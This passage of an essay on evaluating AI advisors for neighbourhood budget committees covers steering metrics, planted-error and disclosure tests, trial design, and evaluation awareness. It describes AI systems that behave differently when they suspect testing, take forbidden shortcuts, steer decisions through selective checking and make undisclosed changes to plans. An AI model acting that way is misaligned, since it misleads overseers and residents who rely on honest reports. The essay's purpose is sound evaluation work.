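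p should come from a private survey, for example one that asks residents to divide 100 points among their goals. m should be an average over many drafts with differently worded requests, as in IssueBench. The measure is misleading when p and m are close. With p = 0.6, m = 0.58 and d = 0.57, s is 1.5, which looks like severe steering even though the draft is only 3 percentage points from what residents wanted. A tester should therefore use cases where p and m are far apart.

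Even a reliable s can't distinguish good advice from bad. The advisor in the example may have moved the money because its training biased it toward drains, or because it found that the town had already signed a contract for half the budget. Or the committee may have accepted its suggestion of 50 percent after a long discussion. In all three cases, s is 1/3. An advisor that copies residents' priorities into a plan based on a false price gets a perfect score of 0.

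So the tester also needs to check what the advisor told the committee and whether its reasons were good. The tester could leave out any part of the gap that the advisor explained openly and correctly. If the contract accounts for 8 of the 10 missing points and the advisor said so, only 2 points are unexplained, and s falls from 0.33 to 0.07. Residents on both sides of the dispute and people who know the subject should judge the explanation. Because s covers only numbers, the tester has to look separately for steering through wording or missing options.

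### Tests with a known right answer

A tester can learn more from cases designed so that the right behavior is clear in advance. At least four kinds of cases would be useful for testing a local advisor.

**Swapped priorities.** The tester changes what residents want and keeps the town, its costs and its rules the same. If the share residents want for everyday places falls from 60 to 20 percent, the share in the draft should also fall by 40 points. If it falls by only 27, residents' wishes carry about two thirds of the weight. This is the same result as before, but getting it doesn't require an unprompted draft. The tester should also check whether the advisor argues equally well for the hall and for the drains. One project may be easier to defend, so judges should compare the advisor's applications with ones written by a professional grant writer for the same projects.

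**Planted errors.** The tester puts a mistake in the committee's folder, such as the wrong price for the riverside path. The advisor passes if it reports the mistake, and fails if it repeats or silently corrects it. Some folders should contain no mistake, because otherwise an advisor that questions everything would get full marks. The mistakes should also make different projects look better. Suppose an advisor catches 45 of 50 errors that make the hall look better but only 30 of 50 that make the drains look better. Each correction is accurate, but the advisor is steering the decision by checking the hall, the residents' favorite, more strictly.

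To test whether the advisor omits minority views, the tester can write a transcript in which a known number of speakers hold one, then ask for a summary. Different versions should place the same remarks at the beginning, middle or end, and vary how many people make them, perhaps from 1 to 12 out of 30. The summary should include the view, its reasons and roughly how many people held it. People who hold the view should judge the summary, since someone who disagrees may not notice that it leaves out the best argument for the view.

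**Disclosure of changes.** The tester asks the advisor to tidy up a plan and list what it changed. A person then compares the two versions, marks every change in meaning and counts how many are on the advisor's list. The list alone isn't enough, as shown by the model that claimed to have cut its budget to three projects. The advisor should also put important changes first, because a committee could miss a new price among 60 corrected commas.

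Testers need more drafts than they might expect. Suppose an advisor makes an undisclosed change in 2 percent of its drafts. The chance that 50 drafts contain no such change is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so a clean result would prove little. With 150 drafts, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

### Trying it on real committees

An advisor that passes these tests may still work badly with people. Before releasing one, a council could try it on people using a procedure like the one from the Lausanne experiment, which Hausladen and colleagues offer to cities for testing briefings and advisors. Simulated residents would be cheaper, but Flechtner's results suggest they would disagree too little to test an advisor well.

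The next step is a trial with committees that have real decisions to make. Suppose a county has 40 neighborhood committees with nine members each. The county could give the advisor to half of them, chosen by lottery, and the usual staff help to the rest. Members of a committee influence one another, so the trial would provide closer to 40 independent results than 360, and it would reliably detect only large effects. The county could instead compare two versions of the advisor, one that raises objections before the vote and one that only drafts. It would learn more about deference that way, but not whether the committees needed an advisor at all.

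A good trial would measure different outcomes at different times.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the advisor starts | Members' private ratings of the options, and their reasons |
| Just after the vote | The same ratings again, whether members can say what their choice gives up, and whether those who lost find their reasons in the plan |
| Within three months | Mistakes an independent engineer finds, and what the council changed |
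| After a year | Whether members and other residents still support the plan |
| After three years or more | Whether the project works, and who is maintaining it |

Satisfaction is also worth recording, but Olken's results from Indonesia are a reason not to judge the trial's success by it. The survey after a year would show whether opinions drift back, as they did after America in One Room. The county should publish its list of outcomes before the trial begins, so that neither it nor the company selling the advisor can later pick the result that looks best.

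Nobody should plant errors in a live committee's folder unless the members have agreed to it and someone will remove the errors before the vote.

### When the advisor recognizes the test

All of this assumes that an advisor behaves the same way in a test as it does with a real committee, which is becoming harder to assume. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. In 96 percent of the runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese technology news site (凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026)). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind that warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are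 weakening faster than the institute expected.

A model can suspect a test and still behave normally. But Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of the transcripts from one of its audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for reporting little about whether this awareness made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

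A model's guess about what a test measures may affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is.

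A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the other direction, using a task that tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut the share of attempts with a shortcut from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

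An advisor that guesses it is being tested with planted errors might check every price more carefully than it would for a real clerk. An advisor that thinks the test is about obedience might copy a price it would otherwise have questioned. Testers can make the purpose harder to guess by using folders from finished projects, including their irrelevant emails and duplicate quotes, instead of tidy records for an invented town with one obvious mistake. They can also run each case with and without a line that reveals the purpose. If the results differ, the advisor's behavior depends on what it thinks the tester wants. Matching results don't rule this out, because the advisor may have guessed the purpose even without the line.

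The best check therefore uses real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as only one method, alongside monitoring during training and deployment and deliberate attempts to expose bad behavior. With the committees' permission, a council could do a modest version of this by picking 150 real drafts at random each year and having someone compare them with the minutes, looking for changes that nobody had asked for or heard about. If the advisor makes undisclosed changes in 1 percent of test drafts but 6 percent of real ones, the council should judge it by the 6 percent.
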